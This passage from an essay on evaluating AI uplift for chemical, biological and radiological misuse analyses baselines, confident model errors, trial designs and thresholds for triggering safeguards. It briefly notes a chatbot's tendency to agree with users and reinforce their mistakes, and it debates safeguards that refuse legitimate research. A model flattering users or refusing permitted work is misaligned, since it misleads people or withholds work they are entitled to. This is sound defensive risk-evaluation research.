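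Even the companies see only some of the questions users ask, because some models run on a user's own computer and the developer never receives what is typed. A careful plotter has good reason to prefer one of these models, and someone who openly asks ChatGPT for a poison recipe is probably not very careful. The hundreds of users OpenAI detected may therefore be less competent than those it missed.

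When a chat log survives, it is better evidence than investigators usually have about printed manuals, because it records the full instructions, the time, and any follow-up questions that suggest the user was stuck. Specialists could grade the instructions for critical errors and compare them with what a search engine would have returned, and a court or company could then publish their conclusions without the instructions. In the review described by the Journal, experts apparently graded the exchanges but went no further. It would be safe to release how many exchanges they read and what share they found sound.

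## How flawed instructions change the measurement of uplift

Measuring uplift means comparing how people do with and without a model, and flawed instructions complicate both sides. A person searching the web may pick up folklore, while a model may repeat it, add its own mistakes, or give sound advice that a search would have missed.

### What "already online" leaves out

In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly raise the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes this in support of a similar view.

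The commission's premise could be true even if models gave people a lot of uplift. Suppose a search finds ten pages about a task, and two of them give sound instructions. A novice who can't tell which are sound and picks a page at random has a 20% chance of getting a good one. A model trained on the same ten pages might give the sound version 70% of the time. The novice would then be three and a half times as likely to start with sound instructions, even though the model had supplied no new facts. But the model might instead repeat a wrong version that most of the pages share and give sound instructions only 5% of the time, in which case the novice would do better to search.

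The premise is more persuasive where good material is easy to find. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models gave no advantage once both groups had the key paper. In a much larger Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little or no training in the field write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using an unreleased model and others using ordinary search. In 69% of the chemical cases, experts rated the model's instruction at least as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, yet the chemical plans also showed no technical uplift. Only the radiological plans met the study's criteria for material uplift.

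Perhaps the people using search found chemical information that was just as good, or perhaps the people using the model couldn't turn its answers into better plans. Gupta and colleagues graded the plans but not the web pages, so their results fit either explanation.

The internet also keeps changing, as search engines now include AI answers and AI-written text has spread across the web. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, mentions that Anthropic has defined its internet-only condition as "2023 level online resources". This definition is meant to keep AI out of the baseline.

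The choice of baseline year can change the measured uplift substantially. Suppose four successive models each raise people's chance of success by five percentage points. The fourth model then gives an uplift of 20 points over the internet of 2023, but only five over what people were already using the month before its release. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the total effect of AI and the second the effect of releasing one more model. A company that used only the second could report a small uplift every time while the total kept growing.

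Many trained people already use AI in their work, so a group without it may no longer be a realistic comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This design avoids the need to find people who don't use AI. But it can't reveal a mistake that both models make, because the mistake would hold both groups back equally.

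### A four-step example

Suppose a harmless task has four necessary steps, and a person using only the internet has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. A model that raises the chance of success to 80% on three steps and doesn't affect the fourth brings the chance of finishing to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 25.6%, about four times as high. But if the model also gives confident but wrong instructions for the fourth step, and cuts the chance of getting it right to 10%, the chance of finishing is only 5.1%, slightly lower than with the internet alone.

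| | Steps 1 to 3, each | Step 4 | Average step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Model helps with three steps | 80% | 50% | 72.5% | 25.6% |
| Model helps with three and misleads on the fourth | 80% | 10% | 62.5% | 5.1% |
| Internet only, five tries at step 4 | 50% | 97% | 62% | 12.1% |
| Misleading model, five tries at step 4 | 80% | 41% | 70% | 21.0% |

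An evaluator who averaged the scores for the four steps would miss the damage, because with the misleading model the average rises from 50% to 62.5% while the chance of finishing falls by almost a fifth. Since the model helps with the other steps, the score for the fourth could fall as low as 12.2% before the person would be better off with the internet alone.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a related point about biological weapons. A whole project can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest stage, so large gains at the early stages, which depend mostly on information, may not matter much unless later stages improve too. This holds for the absolute increase in the chance of success, but not for the ratio. Suppose a project has four steps, and the fourth has a 1% chance of success with or without the model. Raising the chance of success at each of the other three from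 50% to 80% would quadruple the chance of finishing, but only from about 0.13% to 0.51%, or roughly four more successes per thousand attempts.

Retries can reverse the result. If both people can try the fourth step five times, the one using the internet gets it right at least once 97% of the time, and the one with the misleading model 41% of the time. The model user then has a 21.0% chance of finishing, against 12.1% for the internet user. With only two tries, they are roughly level, at 9.7% for the model user and 9.4% for the internet user. A model that is usually helpful and occasionally very wrong can still be worth using when failures are easy to notice and attempts are easy to repeat.

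This assumes that each try has an independent chance of success. Someone who follows the same wrong advice every time would stay at 5.1% despite the extra tries, while the internet user reached 12.1%. Many novices in Active Site's laboratory trial seem to have been stuck this way on the cloning task.

How quickly people discover a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. While designing their pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and sound. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, argues that such confident mistakes can waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely. The volunteers could see that the button wasn't there, whereas a novice who has chosen the wrong materials sees only that the experiment didn't work.

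Folklore is probably harder to avoid than a detail the model made up, because the model tends to repeat the folklore each time the person asks, and anyone who checks the web may find pages that agree.

Someone planning an attack may get little feedback. They can't test some steps without carrying out the attack, and failed attempts can use up materials, injure the plotter or attract the police. For those steps, the single-try rows of the table are the better guide, and a critical error in a model's answer would matter more than in a trial with unlimited attempts.

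### Why benchmarks and trials disagree

By the summer of 2025, models were outscoring virologists on written tests, but novices who used those models in Active Site's laboratory were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one could be right.

Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, point out that specialists write benchmark questions in technical language. A virologist's question already contains the details that matter, but a novice may not know which details those are and might tell the model only that the cells look strange. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a new set of 100 routine laboratory tasks, raises a similar problem with pictures. Existing tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while ordinary laboratory work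 involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

Another explanation is that novices can't spot errors. A novice may act for weeks on a wrong answer that would lower a model's benchmark score by only one mark. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) reports this problem among novices who used ChatGPT to fix faulty machine learning code. Those who started with a mistaken idea of the problem asked badly worded questions and then relied on irrelevant advice, which the study calls falling into "rabbitholes". ChatGPT's tendency to agree with its users could also strengthen the mistaken idea.

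METR emphasises weak prompting as an explanation for the trial's result. A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it, and many people may be slow to learn. If weak prompting is the main reason for the result, the trial underestimates what a determined person could achieve with months of practice. However, the participants had some training, and those who used the models more weren't clearly more successful.

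Others emphasise tacit knowledge. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the Active Site trial and the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The later recount by Rodriguez and colleagues weakens that conclusion for the cloning task, because about half of the people who requested materials went into the laboratory with a plan that couldn't have worked, however skilled they were at lab work.

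Benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) argues that they don't show how much a model's answers vary or how prone it is to catastrophic errors. According to the paper, models may also have seen some of the questions and answers in training. That can't fully explain their high scores in biology, since models have also beaten experts on questions that the UK AI Security Institute keeps private.

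The pattern in Active Site's results looks a little like the misleading model in the four-step example. People with models were ahead at every step the researchers tracked except the last step of cloning, the task in which the models gave so much wrong advice. But only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the difference in completion could be due to chance, and the trial and the benchmarks may disagree less than they seem to.

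These explanations predict different results for the next trial. If weak prompting was the problem, better training for participants should raise their success rate. If the models' errors were the problem, newer models should raise it without any extra training. Neither change would help much if the obstacle was physical skill. METR reports that the trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. If the models' errors were the main obstacle, the lower estimates apply only to models that still make those errors.

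### Choices in designing a test

Graders can mark each part of a plan or judge it as a whole. Marking the parts shows where a plan goes wrong, and two graders are more likely to agree about a single statement than about a long document. Only a judgement of the whole plan accounts for whether one mistake ruins it. Gupta and colleagues had experts score each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and then estimate the chance that the complete plan would work. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations read every plan, and another expert joined when their scores differed widely.

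Checklists can help graders notice mistakes if the people who write them anticipate those mistakes. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark for office and professional work, tests whether an answer would mislead a non-specialist who relied on it. Its designers predicted likely mistakes before testing any model, and 28% of its checklist items require an answer to avoid a particular trap. But checklists can also produce false alarms. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers planted errors in medical answers and gave an automated grader a checklist of error types. The grader often detected several of these types, but it also marked about 45% of the original answers, which had no planted errors, as failing to seek information.

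Blinding graders to the source of a plan takes little effort, and it prevents the kind of bias that may have affected experts who knew they were judging attack manuals. The blinding in Gupta and colleagues' study may have been imperfect, because text written by a model is often easy to recognise. Evaluators could check whether blinding worked by asking graders to guess the source of each plan. Graders don't need to know which texts came from a model to catch the mistakes models tend to make, because they could look for those mistakes in every text.

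The published trials mostly grade what people wrote or made, and give much less information about the quality of what they read. Specialists could mix the web pages that the internet-only group relied on with the model's answers and grade them all by the same standard. Evaluators could then tell whether that group did badly because the pages were wrong or because people misused good ones. A more accurate model should provide a lot of uplift if the pages were wrong, but might not provide much if people couldn't follow sound instructions.

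This grading would add a great deal to the experts' work. In a harmful field, it would also produce a list of the most reliable instructions on the web, so evaluators would have to keep the list secret and publish only totals.

The choice between testing novices and trained people is partly practical. Novices are easier to recruit and start from a similar level, but researchers must define "novice". For the chemical and biological plans, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one relevant college-level course and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the subject. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on an AI company's own staff, who may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers.

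Trained people differ from one another much more than untrained people do, so a trial might need many of them to make two groups comparable. One solution is to compare each person's performance on two similar tasks, one done with a model and one without, with half of the participants using the model first.

Gupta and colleagues used a version of this design without varying the order. One group planned with search on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from having a second day. The researchers also compared people who used the model from the start with people who used only search. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. Plans that people wrote or revised with the model were therefore significantly worse in one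 of the comparisons, which is direct evidence that uplift can be negative.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that harmless stand-in tasks be too hard for most people without a model, similar to what an attacker would do, divided into separate parts, and scored objectively. Separate parts let people attempt a later step even if they failed an earlier one, so researchers learn about every step. The team's own task turned out to be too easy, since most of the internet-only group could complete much of it with some help from an expert when they were stuck. Tasks that ask only for a written plan can deal with real attacks, but many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought such tasks "highly dubious" as a guide to what people could actually do.

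In trials that use harmless stand-in tasks, the internet-only group may also have unusually accurate instructions, because scientists, suppliers and universities publish reliable ones for ordinary laboratory techniques. The baseline could be much lower for harmful subjects whose popular manuals are full of folklore. A trial on harmless tasks would then underestimate the uplift from a model that gave sound instructions. If the model had learned the folklore too, the trial would overestimate its uplift, because the model would be less accurate on the harmful subject than on the harmless one.

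*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Comparing the model's results with those of people using it shows whether people improve its answers or make them worse. A model can't do laboratory work alone, but a skilled technician could follow its instructions exactly, without correcting them. If the technician succeeded where novices failed, the instructions were good enough and the novices lacked skill. If the technician also failed, the instructions were probably the cause.

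Evaluators can also record how confident people are. Zhang and colleagues collected participants' best guesses and confidence at regular intervals, which can show when a model helps, when it stops helping and when it starts to mislead. A common penalty for misplaced confidence is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In that study, people with models were right only about 45% of the time when they were completely certain. Someone who was always certain and right 45% of the time would have an average penalty of 0.55, while someone equally accurate who gave each answer a 45% chance would have an average penalty of about 0.25. An ordinary test would give both the same mark, even though only the second knows to check an answer before acting on it.

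### What to conclude

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues found the research on AI and biological weapons thin and often speculative. The first well-known study had no internet-only group, and later studies with one found no statistically significant uplift. The same contractor had been involved in most of them. Peppin and colleagues also stressed that getting information is only an early stage of making a weapon. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and by some estimates only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials. They wanted researchers to study the whole process rather than what models know.

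Some of this is out of date, because trials by Anthropic and by Zhang and colleagues have since found statistically significant gains on written tasks. A sceptic can reply that these trials didn't test laboratory work, and that the largest trial in a real laboratory found what sceptics would have predicted.

Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) dispute the argument about skill in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They say that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on people's inexperience to prevent it. Very few of Active Site's novices finished the core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory, which could count against this claim, but they had only eight weeks and many had bad advice. *From Protocol to Pipette* adds that a novice might not need laboratory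 skill if trained staff or an automated laboratory carried out a procedure the novice had designed with AI. Neither of the trials it discusses tested this.

Weak evidence can't establish whether the risk is high or low. In particular, a trial that would probably miss a doubling of the odds of success can't show that the risk is low.

A second group thinks trials should focus on trained people. Someone who knows a field can ask better questions and reject more of the wrong answers, so this group expects a partly reliable model to help experts long before it helps novices succeed. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both looked for scientists for their weapons programmes. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

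The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every trained person, all equally likely to attempt something harmful. If a model raises a trained person's chance of success from 10% to 15%, that adds 0.05 expected successes. If it raises each novice's chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, that adds 0.1, twice as many. No trial of practical size could detect the change among novices. But the calculation leaves out that a trained person who succeeds might cause much more harm. It also assumes that the model is equally accurate for everyone, when novices are probably more likely to follow its wrong answers. Comparing trials of experts and novices using the same model would help show how much its errors matter.

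A third group wants safeguards before anyone has proved they are needed. METR's argument is mainly about time. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, alongside quicker tests of each release. This would work only if a developer could tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for a model whose files people have already downloaded. Because safeguards also take months to build, METR thinks developers should have them ready before a trial shows an urgent need.

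Sceptics reply that safeguards can block legitimate research. Peppin and colleagues want policies to follow from precise accounts of how AI would cause harm, supported by rigorous tests. METR answers that using safeguards early gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals. It also separates when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably, so a developer can prepare without restricting everyone at once.

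The remaining question is how much uplift should trigger the restrictions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state before testing what result would change their conclusion. Their made-up example of a good report lists a gain of 30 percentage points among novices as one of several warning signs. METR mentions 15 points as a result that would matter for policy. Gupta and colleagues require a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, both when people write a plan with the model and when they revise one. These figures are illustrations or judgements, not estimates of how many more attacks would succeed.

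If a model falls below any such threshold only because of its mistakes, developers will also need to retest frequently. A developer who had put off building safeguards because of Active Site's result in 2025 would have been relying partly on errors that newer models no longer make.
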